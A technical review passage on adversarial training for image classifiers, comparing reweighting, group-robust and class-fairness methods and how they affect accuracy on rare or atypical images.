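Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by reducing the weight of only those atypical images that look like another class. Their method, Benign Adversarial Training, handles each batch as follows.

1. PGD alters every image, as in plain adversarial training.
2. Each altered image $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ gets a "poisoning score", the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class: $q_i=\max_{t\ne y_i}F_t(x_i^{\text{adv}})$.
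3. The image gets a weight of $w_i=\exp(-\alpha q_i)$ if its memorisation score is above a cut-off and the network misclassifies its altered version. If either condition fails, the weight is 1.
4. The method takes the weighted average of the losses and adds $\beta$ times a second loss, which pushes typical images of different classes apart.
5. A training step updates the network to lower the total.

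Suppose the network mistakes a penguin photographed from behind for a seal, with a probability of 0.8. The penguin's weight is $e^{-0.8}=0.45$ at $\alpha=1$ and $e^{-1.6}=0.20$ at $\alpha=2$. If the network misclassifies a blurred hummingbird with a probability of 0.2, the hummingbird's weight is 0.82 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.67 at $\alpha=2$.

The method lowers the weight of some rare images and never gives a rare image more weight than a typical one. Because $q$ cannot exceed 1, the weight stays above 0.37 at $\alpha=1$ and above 0.13 at $\alpha=2$. It returns to 1 once the network classifies the altered image correctly, although an image with a low weight will probably take longer to reach that point. The score can't distinguish the penguin from a seal mislabelled "bird", because in both cases the network confidently predicts a different class from the label.

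The second loss, which Xu and colleagues call the discrimination loss, uses only typical images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DL}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(h_i\cdot h_k/\tau)}\right].$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal representation of an altered image, just before the final layer. Images $i$ and $j$ belong to the same class, the $K$ images $k$ belong to other classes, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when typical images of the same class have similar representations and typical images of different classes have dissimilar ones. Minimising it can keep apples recognisable while the network learns the unusual plate, but doesn't directly help the network learn the plate.

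The method also needs a memorisation score for every training image. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks to estimate these scores for CIFAR-100, so using the method on a new dataset could take a lot of computation.

### Raising the weight of vulnerable images

Two methods do nearly the opposite. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives more weight to images near the decision boundary.

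GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by counting the attack steps, $\kappa$, for which an image stays correctly classified. With at most $K$ steps, the weight before rescaling within the batch is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0$ and ten steps, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that withstands seven has a weight of 0.02. An image that the network misclassifies even without an attack has $\kappa=0$ and a weight close to 1. The penguin and any mislabelled image therefore get the same weight, almost the highest possible, while an ordinary songbird that survives the whole attack gets a weight near zero. The paper mentions discarding images far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but GAIRAT doesn't do so.

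The argument for these weights is that adversarial training uses up a network's capacity, so training should concentrate on the images that determine the boundary. In the paper's experiments, even large networks made errors on altered CIFAR-10 training images after 100 epochs. Dong and colleagues later trained networks that fitted random labels under attack, which suggests that the earlier errors had more to do with training than with capacity.

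Neither method measures rarity, and a rare bird isn't always closer to the boundary than an ordinary one. In the threshold example, where the rare group does lie near the other class, the model protected that group only once the group's weight exceeded about 16.7, and the attack then succeeded on every negative.

### Accuracy on atypical images

Xu and colleagues compared these methods with TRADES and reported results on atypical test images separately. They used PGD to attack a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255, and a ResNet32 on 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet at 4/255.

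| Method | CIFAR-100: all, clean | Atypical, clean | Atypical, robust | Tiny ImageNet: all, clean | Atypical, clean | Atypical, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.6% | 37.3% | 10.9% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 9.6% |
| MART | 51.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 56.2% | 41.4% | 13.6% |
| GAIRAT | 58.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 58.4% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| Benign Adversarial Training, $\alpha=1$ | 59.5% | 36.3% | 8.7% | 59.4% | 48.4% | 10.2% |
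| Benign Adversarial Training, $\alpha=2$ | 59.3% | 33.1% | 7.4% | 59.4% | 45.7% | 10.9% |

On CIFAR-100, TRADES beats Benign Adversarial Training on both accuracy measures for atypical images, even though TRADES doesn't reweight anything. Benign Adversarial Training leads TRADES by 2.9 points in overall clean accuracy at $\alpha=1$, but much of that lead comes from typical images, on which it scores 92.3% against 88.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, Benign Adversarial Training has the best clean accuracy on atypical images, almost ten points above TRADES.

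The method's accuracy on atypical CIFAR-100 images is 36.3%, compared with 29.5% for the most robust checkpoint of plain adversarial training and 40.1% for the most accurate one. It recovers about two thirds of the accuracy on atypical images that early stopping loses, with almost the same overall robustness as the early-stopped network.

The weights probably didn't cause that recovery. Doubling $\alpha$ reduces the weight of the affected images further, and clean accuracy on atypical images then falls by about three points on both datasets. A likelier explanation is that Benign Adversarial Training can run to the end. Its robustness doesn't collapse in the late epochs, so training doesn't have to stop before the network has fitted the atypical images. For the other methods, Xu and colleagues chose checkpoints as the original papers advised, and they note that robustness peaked around epoch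 80 of 160. The table may partly compare short training with long training. They also tested different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but report only overall accuracy for those runs, so we don't know how much each part of the method affects accuracy on atypical images.

Raising the weight of vulnerable images has mixed results. GAIRAT's clean accuracy on atypical images is 2.1 points higher than that of plain training's most robust checkpoint on CIFAR-100, and 4.2 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. MART's is 4.2 points lower than the checkpoint's on CIFAR-100 and about the same on Tiny ImageNet, although MART is more robust on atypical images on both datasets. MART may be gaining robustness on these images by giving up clean accuracy, which is what Sanyal and colleagues claim rare groups lose.

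Small differences in the table are unreliable. Xu and colleagues report results for Benign Adversarial Training with the settings that worked best, but they ran the other methods with their published settings. A one-point gap, such as the one between TRADES and Benign Adversarial Training on atypical CIFAR-100 images, could also easily be due to chance.

### Stronger attacks

A network can appear robust because the test attack searches badly. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found this problem in GAIRAT. They changed one detail of PGD, multiplying the network's raw class scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. This affects only the search for an altered image, not the network.

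Multiplying the network's scores by 10 matters because PGD follows a gradient that favors raising the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, the most likely wrong class 0.9, and eight other classes 0.5 each. Before the multiplication, the most likely wrong class gets about 16% of the gradient's total weight on wrong classes, and the other eight share the rest. Afterward, it gets about 87%. This should help an attacker most when a network's scores are close together.

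On CIFAR-10, the multiplication cut GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. It weakened the attack against a plain adversarially trained network, whose lowest robust accuracy, 46.73%, came under ordinary PGD. Under the stronger attack for each, GAIRAT was less robust than the plain method it was meant to improve. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same tendency for GAIRAT and for MAIL, another method that gives more weight to images near the boundary.

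GAIRAT showed an even larger drop in later tests with AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks. In *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023) trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 five times with each method.

| Weights added to plain adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 55.72% | 52.51% |
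| GAIRAT | 86.20% | 57.46% | 41.39% |
| MAIL | 84.98% | 57.51% | 47.29% |
| Prototype-based weights | 87.03% | 57.73% | 53.92% |

GAIRAT and MAIL look better than the unweighted method under PGD and much worse under AutoAttack.

Xu and colleagues didn't see such a collapse on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, their ResNet18 networks scored between 23.6%, for the most robust checkpoint from plain training, and 24.4%, for MART. GAIRAT scored 23.8%, and Benign Adversarial Training scored 24.3% or 24.0%. But MART's lead over plain training shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8. On the wider network, Benign Adversarial Training reached 24.8%, 2.3 points above plain training, so its overall robustness seems to be real.

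They ran AutoAttack only on the whole test set, so the robust accuracies for atypical images (7.4% to 13.6%) all come from PGD and are probably too high. MART's are the most doubtful, because its overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, twice the drop for TRADES. Clean accuracy on atypical images doesn't depend on the attack, so that part of the comparison is still valid.

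### Separate weights for clean and altered images

The prototype-based weights in the last row come from Zhang, Hong and Zhao's own method, which gives each atypical image two weights, a higher one for its unaltered version and a lower one for its altered version. If rare images help clean accuracy and hurt robustness, as Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest, using two weights makes more sense than raising or lowering a single one.

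The method keeps a "codebook" of 2,048 prototypes, which are points in the network's internal representation space. During training, each prototype moves towards the images closest to it, so the prototypes settle where images are common. An image's distance $d$ from its nearest prototype then serves as a measure of how atypical it is. The two weights are

$$w_{\text{clean}}=e^{d_{\text{clean}}/10},\qquad w_{\text{altered}}=e^{-d_{\text{altered}}/10},$$

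and the loss for each image is

$$0.2\,w_{\text{clean}}\,L(x,y)+0.8\,w_{\text{altered}}\,L(x^{\text{adv}},y).$$

Suppose both versions of a songbird are at a distance of 1 and both versions of a cassowary are at a distance of 5. The songbird's coefficients in the loss are 0.22 for the unaltered image and 0.72 for the altered one, so the unaltered image accounts for 23% of the total. The cassowary's coefficients are 0.33 and 0.49, so its unaltered image accounts for 40%. In the threshold example, giving unaltered inputs half of the loss was enough to restore the rare group's clean accuracy without reducing robustness, which is some reason to expect this method to help.

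Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on atypical images, so we can't tell whether the weights help with them. Their method gained 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points under AutoAttack over plain adversarial training, but some of that gain may come from an added loss on unaltered images, which the plain method lacks. TRADES already has such a loss, and adding the weights to it raised clean accuracy from 84.37% to 85.07% and AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 55.60%. The method also prevented most of the decline in robustness late in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD fell from 27.1% to 22.0% by the end of plain adversarial training, but only from 30.5% to 30.1% with the weights. A network could therefore train long enough to fit atypical images without losing much robustness.

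The distance may not measure rarity very well. The codebook ignores labels, so a plate that looks like an apple could lie close to an apple prototype and count as typical. Zhang and colleagues also update the codebook only with images that the network misclassifies, so the prototypes represent common mistakes more than common images. The images with the lowest weights do include oddly coloured frogs and trucks that look like toys, which is encouraging, but the researchers didn't compare the distances with memorisation scores. They also leave attacks designed against their method to future work.

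### Softer labels

More recent methods change how confident a network must be in a hard image's label. Lee and colleagues do this by softening the labels. They count how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image in the first 90 epochs, and rescale the counts to a difficulty $s$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the target probability for the correct class is $1-(1-\lambda)s$, and the other classes share the remainder equally. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.7$, a bird image of difficulty 1 has a target of 70% "bird" and about 3% for each other class, while one of difficulty 0 keeps 100% "bird".

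They compared this with removing the hardest 10% of images, using wide networks and an adaptive attack that is stronger than PGD.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.19% | 51.80% | 62.88% | 27.36% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 62.28% | 28.05% |
| Softer labels for hard images | 87.13% | 54.03% | 62.95% | 29.33% |

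Softening the labels improved robustness more than removing the images and left overall clean accuracy almost unchanged. This is promising for rare groups because the network still learns the correct label. But average clean accuracy can hide large changes in accuracy on atypical images. In Xu and colleagues' results, early stopping changed the average by 0.9 points and accuracy on atypical images by 10.6 points. Lee and colleagues' results tables contain only averages.

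Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied networks that learn from a robust teacher network's probabilities. They first identified the CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks consistently fail to learn. Across 60 ResNet-18s, with ten random starts for each of six training methods, every network failed on the same 5,217 images at its most robust checkpoint. Replacing easier images with images from this set worsened the decline in robustness late in training, both in plain adversarial training and with a teacher that was confident about the hard images.

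A teacher that was unsure about these images largely prevented the decline. Averaged over five ways of learning from a teacher, students' robust accuracy fell 7.2 points from its peak when the teacher was confident and 0.5 points when it was unsure. The unsure teacher's students were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images (85.1% against 84.3%). The two teachers are different networks, so their confidence on hard images may not be the only cause of these differences.

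When a teacher model gives every class a similar probability for an image, the effect is much the same as giving that image a very low weight. With two classes, a teacher that gives each a probability of one half trains the student equally towards both labels. If the student also gives each a probability of one half, the two effects cancel out and the image has no effect on training.

Lee and Chung prove that, in a simplified model, this prevents the student from memorising noise and lets it become robust. But the student in their model can't represent the feature that identifies the hard images, and the theorem measures test error only on the other images. It therefore doesn't show what happens to test images that resemble the hard ones.

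The number of images that every network got wrong also depended on network size, falling from 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a large WRN-34-10. A larger network may therefore fit many rare images without reweighting. But Xu and colleagues' wider network fit such images in CIFAR-100 and still misclassified most of the matching test images.

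## Does telling the model about sub-groups help?

Reweighting methods weight each image separately, according to how hard it is to classify or defend. If researchers have labels for the groups within a class, they can train the network to predict the group or track its loss on each group during training. If not, they can look for groups in a network's internal representations. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from standard training.

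### Finer labels, merged afterwards

Sanyal and colleagues hypothesise that a network learns better features if it has to tell the sub-populations of a class apart. To separate cassowaries from songbirds, for example, it has to learn what a cassowary looks like. After training, the researchers merge the labels, so that "cassowary" and "songbird" both count as "bird".

They tried this on the small discs along a diagonal, where a straight line can separate the two colours only with a very thin margin. They gave every disc its own label, so that *k* discs of each colour became 2*k* classes, trained a deep network in the standard way, and then merged the labels back into two. A single line can't separate every disc from its neighbours, so the network needed a more complex boundary. The margins were wider than those from standard training on two labels, but narrower than those from adversarial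 training. This result is also shown only as a picture, without error rates.

They then repeated the test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 fine classes form 20 coarse ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on the fine labels and added up its raw scores within each coarse class. At every perturbation radius they plotted, this network had lower adversarial error than a ResNet-50 trained on the coarse labels.

Part of that difference could come from the attack. Adding five scores can make the merged scores larger, and the experiments on GAIRAT showed that the scale of the scores alone can weaken PGD. Adding raw scores is also an odd way to merge labels. Suppose the five fine classes in the correct coarse class have scores of 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2, and the five in another coarse class each have a score of 1. Among these ten fine classes, the network gives the correct one a probability of over 99%, but the sums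 are 0 and 5, so the merged network chooses the wrong coarse class. Adding the probabilities instead would avoid this.

Even taken at face value, the CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about rare groups under adversarial training. Both networks had standard training, and Sanyal and colleagues didn't report accuracy for any subclass. None of the subclasses was rare either, because the fine classes are all the same size. Finer labels may help a network learn a rare group that has its own label, but the new classes will still contain atypical images, as CIFAR-100's fine classes do in large numbers.

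Combining fine labels with adversarial training could also create conflicts that the coarse task doesn't have. Suppose two groups of the positive class are at 1 and 2 on a line, and the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.6. No model can assign the right fine label to both groups under attack, because the attacker can move inputs from either group to 1.5. Confusing the two groups does no harm once their labels are merged, so computing the adversarial loss on the merged probabilities would avoid penalising it.

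### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the original classes but needs a group label for every training image. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

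where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The network doesn't need the group labels at test time.

Jumping from one worst group to another can make training unstable, so the algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shifts the emphasis gradually. It gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then updates the network, multiplying each group's gradient by its weight.

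Suppose a class has 4,950 ordinary birds with an average loss of 0.2 and 50 cassowaries with an average loss of 2.0. The weights start equal and $\eta$ is 0.5. (The published algorithm works through one example at a time, but updating both groups at once makes the arithmetic simpler.)

| | Ordinary birds | Cassowaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Weight × $e^{\eta L_g}$ | 0.55 | 1.36 |
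| New weight | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Loss after a training step | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Next weight | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal. At weights of 0.29 for ordinary birds and 0.71 for cassowaries, one cassowary counts as much as about 240 ordinary birds. In standard training, the 50 cassowaries together get 1% of the weight.

How much this helps depends on how closely the network fits its training data. The next table shows the test accuracy of ResNet50 networks on Waterbirds.

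| Waterbirds | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to correct. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and its smallest group is blond men. After training to convergence, standard training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With early stopping, standard training scored 25.0% and group DRO 88.3%.

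Early stopping therefore hurt the worst group under the average loss, but helped it under group DRO. Xu and colleagues found that early stopping also lowers accuracy on atypical images in adversarial training. If group DRO reversed that effect too, a network could keep the robustness it gains from stopping early without losing so much accuracy on rare groups. This is probably the best reason to combine group DRO with adversarial training, although a duck on grass, where the background is unusual, is a different problem from a cassowary, where the bird itself is unusual.

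Giving every group the same total weight achieves much of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with equal weights and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, equal weights did slightly worse than standard training, while group DRO did 11 points better.

Group DRO loses less accuracy with some kinds of imperfect group labels than with others. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups. Missing labels reduced accuracy more in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 83% on the worst group with full labels but 44% with partial ones, below the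 60% from standard training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) uses a probability for each group instead of a fixed label, to reduce the number of labels needed.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Most datasets have no group labels at all. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced a method called GEORGE that estimates them:

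1. Train a standard network on the class labels.
2. Record its internal representation of each training image, just before the final layer, and compress it to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the images of each class separately. Common clustering methods missed small groups, so GEORGE splits the clusters further and discards those that look spurious.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the checkpoint that does best on its worst validation cluster.

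The network's answer depends only on its representation of an image. If the representations of cassowaries and songbirds had the same distribution, the network would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the representations differ to some extent, and clustering could detect that difference.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MNIST with 95% of the eights missing, where the task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the rare subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls into the cluster. Each value is a minimum that the clusters reached in at least 80% of runs.

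| Rare subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Worst subclass, standard | Worst subclass, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eights (MNIST) | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 40.3% | 53.7% |

The clusters are far from pure. With a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.91, one cluster would contain about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land, along with over 200 other waterbirds. Group DRO still gained 13 points from using these clusters. The paper's headline gain of "up to 22 percentage points" comes from another comparison on Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 60.7% to 83.3%. In that comparison, the validation set had a larger share of the rare subclasses than the training set, which made it easier to choose a good checkpoint.

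On CelebA, GEORGE's accuracy on the worst subclass remained far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true subclass labels. The standard network's representations didn't separate blond men well. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, precision rose to 0.93 and accuracy on the worst subclass to 87.3%. But on the other datasets, the pretrained representations worked worse than the original ones.

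The fourth dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones show a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. Neither GEORGE nor even group DRO with the true labels improved results on the images without a patch. Some subclasses are hard because they resemble another class, and group labels can't remove that difficulty.

Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, GEORGE can learn roughly as efficiently as group DRO with the true subclass labels. Each subclass has to follow its own Gaussian distribution in some feature space that the method can access. They also assume soft cluster assignments, which give each image a probability of belonging to each subclass.

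The clusters are also useful for measurement. A standard network on Waterbirds had 97.3% accuracy on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster, and 63.3% on the true worst subclass. The clusters understated the gap but revealed it without group labels. Researchers could measure an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy in the same way, without changing how they train it.

An earlier method relies on people to decide what the rare images have in common. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give each test image a commonality score:

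$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\sum_i a_i(x)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}.$$

Here $j$ is the class that the network predicts, $a_i(x)$ is 1 if neuron $i$ in the second-to-last layer is active for image $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of training images of class $j$ that activate neuron $i$. If three neurons have counts of 90, 60 and 10, an image that activates only the first two scores 150/160, or 0.94, and one that activates only the third scores 0.06.

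Paterson and colleagues showed 20 volunteers, in nine small groups, the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring images. Eight of the nine groups noticed that the low-scoring fours in MNIST had a closed, triangular top. Only 377 of the 5,842 fours in the training set (about 6%) had this shape. Most groups also noticed crossed sevens (13% of sevens) and, in a set of pet photographs, light-coloured cats. But Paterson and colleagues couldn't see a common feature when they looked at a random sample of misclassified cats.

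The score is flawed because an image that activates few neurons gets a low score even if those neurons are common. The groups it found are also much larger than a single cassowary image. Once people have described a rare group, though, they can collect more examples of it or copy existing ones. Paterson and colleagues, for example, added 1,000 more triangular fours to the training set.

### Combining groups with adversarial training

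A brief search found no published experiment that combines adversarial training with labelled or discovered groups inside a class. The closest match, *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), applies distributionally robust optimisation to adversarial training, but its groups appear to be whole classes.

The obvious combination would minimise the highest adversarial loss of any group. In the threshold example, with negatives at 0, rare positives at 1 and a radius of 0.6, this produces a useless model. An attack can move negatives up to 0.6 and rare positives down to 0.4, so a model that gives attacked negatives a low probability of being positive must give attacked rare positives an even lower one. The worst group's loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every input a probability of one half.

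A less extreme combination would keep the average adversarial loss and apply the worst-group objective only to unaltered inputs. If the two parts are weighted equally, the best threshold in the same example is about 0.75, which classifies every unaltered input correctly and still protects both large groups. Real images from different classes are probably too far apart in pixel values for the extreme failure to occur at the usual radius, but a milder version could occur if the network represents two groups almost identically.

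To discover groups, researchers would also have to choose which network's representations to cluster. Sohoni and colleagues' argument that a gap in accuracy between groups implies some separation between their representations also holds for adversarially trained networks, but separated groups don't necessarily form compact clusters. If an adversarially trained network mistakes some cassowaries for dogs and others for horses, the cassowaries' representations may be scattered. Clustering a standard or pretrained network's representations and using those groups in adversarial training would avoid this problem, although the CelebA results show that the choice of network matters a lot.

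Very small groups are a more serious obstacle because models can generalise poorly to them. Under group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. To compensate, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant. The best value of $C$ on Waterbirds was 2, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

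That correction adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 images, but 2 for a group of one. Guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.69, so a network could guess on every large group and the single image would still have the highest corrected loss. Most of the test images that Feldman and Zhang linked to training images in CIFAR-100 depended on just one training image, which means that many rare groups are this small. Choosing checkpoints would also be difficult, because one image changes the accuracy of a five-image validation group by 20 percentage points.

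If every image is its own group, the worst "group" may well be a mislabelled image. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether group methods can tell mislabelled images from rare ones, using standard training. The researchers added mislabelled images to Waterbirds until they made up 1% of the training set, each with a small trigger pattern that an attacker could use later. GEORGE put 98.5% of these images into its smallest cluster, along with 93.4% of the waterbirds on land, and Group DRO then gave extra weight to both. The attack succeeded on 15.8% of test images, compared with 0.4% when the researchers kept the mislabelled images out of the cluster, and average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 79.4%.

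Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, planted images have a higher loss than images from any genuine group. Suppose a network gives minority images an average probability of 0.6 for their labels and planted images 0.1, both with a standard deviation of at most 0.058. A minority image then has a lower loss than a planted one more than 90% of the time, so a method that selects images with a high loss will select the planted ones first. The theorem doesn't rule out using a second cut-off to discard the images with the very highest losses, but whoever applies the method would need to know where to set it.

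Natural labelling errors don't share a trigger, so they may be less likely to form a separate cluster, but they could still outnumber a rare group. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) studies group methods with 10% to 30% of labels changed at random. On Waterbirds, 10% would be about 480 images, more than eight times the number of waterbirds on land. Giving these errors more weight could do more harm in adversarial training than in standard training, since fitting a wrong label can also make nearby images easier to attack.

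Removing suspicious images before training doesn't solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried a defence that discards outlying training images, and it also discarded most of the smallest group. On a subset of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the defence and 54.8% when they prevented it from discarding minority images. Combining the defence with group methods didn't fix this. A person comparing 25 unusual fours can see that they are correctly labelled, so someone may need to inspect some of the images in a discovered group, as in Paterson and colleagues' method, before training gives that group more weight.

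## Do methods for evening out classes help groups inside a class?

Classification datasets always label classes but rarely label the groups inside them, so researchers have mostly measured the unequal effects of adversarial training between whole classes, and have developed most remedies for classes too. Some remedies target classes that are hard to recognise, and others target classes with few images. Both kinds might also help rare groups, which always have few images and are often hard to recognise.

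### Cats and cars

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class imbalance can't explain differences in accuracy between its classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on it in the standard way and adversarially, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. (Xu and Liu also led the work on atypical CIFAR-100 images.)

| Class | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
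|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between cars and cats from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. With standard training, their worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below the average accuracy of 92.9%. With adversarial training, it was about 30 points below an average of 78.9%. Different network designs and optimisers did poorly on the same classes, so they conclude that the cause lies in the data. Their network often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, and they suggest that classes do badly when another class has very similar features.

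Adversarial training may widen the gap between easy and hard classes by multiplying their errors by a similar factor, without treating hard classes in a special way. In the table above, the clean error roughly tripled for both cats (11.3% to 34.8%) and cars (1.8% to 6.1%). If errors also tripled inside a class, a typical group with a 2% error would lose four points of accuracy, and a rare group with a 25% error would lose fifty.

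### Hard classes and small classes

Xu and colleagues also show that adversarial training can favour an easy class even when average accuracy hardly changes. In their model, two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite centres, and the harder class is more spread out. When an attacker moves the two classes towards each other, the best linear boundary shifts towards the harder class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the easier one's.

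The size of the shift depends on the parameters. In the plotted case, with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and a radius of 0.5, the harder class's clean error rises from about 1.1% to 1.5%, while the easier one's falls from about 0.8% to 0.5%. The rise matches the results for cats in direction but not in size, and in the real network the error rose for cars too.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied classes of different sizes. They split the harm into one part that comes from robustness itself and another that comes from the imbalance. In their worked example, each input has four strong features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak features, which average 0.5 and −0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by 0.75. The larger class is $R$ times as common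 as the smaller one, and the smaller class's clean error is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log R}{2a}-b\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For the best standard classifier, $a=b=4$. For the best robust one, $a=0.5$ and $b=2$. The larger class has the same formula with a minus sign before $\log R$.

| Clean error | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, either class | 0.003% | 2.3% |
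| $R=7.4$, larger class | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| $R=7.4$, smaller class | 0.009% | 50% |

The first row shows the effect of robustness alone. An attacker can reverse the average of every weak feature, so the robust classifier ignores those features and loses some accuracy on both classes. The other rows add the effect of imbalance. Under attack, the strong features average only 0.25. This is weak evidence, so the classifier makes fewer errors overall by favouring the common class. The smaller class's error rises from 2.3% to 50%, while the larger class's falls almost to zero.

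This second effect seems relevant to rare groups even when the classes are balanced. In the threshold example, each class makes up half of the data, but negatives outnumber the rare positives near the boundary 50 to 3, or about 16.7 to 1, so the imbalance there is severe. Hu and colleagues' theorem treats each class as a single cloud, so it doesn't formally cover this case.

The theorem also depends on the shape of the data. When the classes have heavy tails, where extreme values are common, robustness can leave the gap between the classes unchanged or narrow it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the extra gap from robust training grew with the imbalance, as predicted. On CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, it fell almost to zero at imbalance ratios of 5 and 10, because the standard network already misclassified nearly all of the smaller class.

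### Training more on the worst class

The simplest remedy for a weak class is to give it more weight. Benz and colleagues did this after every epoch, adding 0.05 to the weight of each class with below-average accuracy and subtracting 0.05 from the others. The worst class's clean accuracy rose from roughly 49% to 65%, but average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, and average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

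Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, found a less costly rule. Their method, class focused online learning, changes how often training draws each class:

1. Draw a class $y$ with probability $p_y$, and then draw one of its images at random.
2. Alter the image with PGD and train on it.
3. If the network misclassifies the altered image, raise the class's score by an amount proportional to $1/p_y$.
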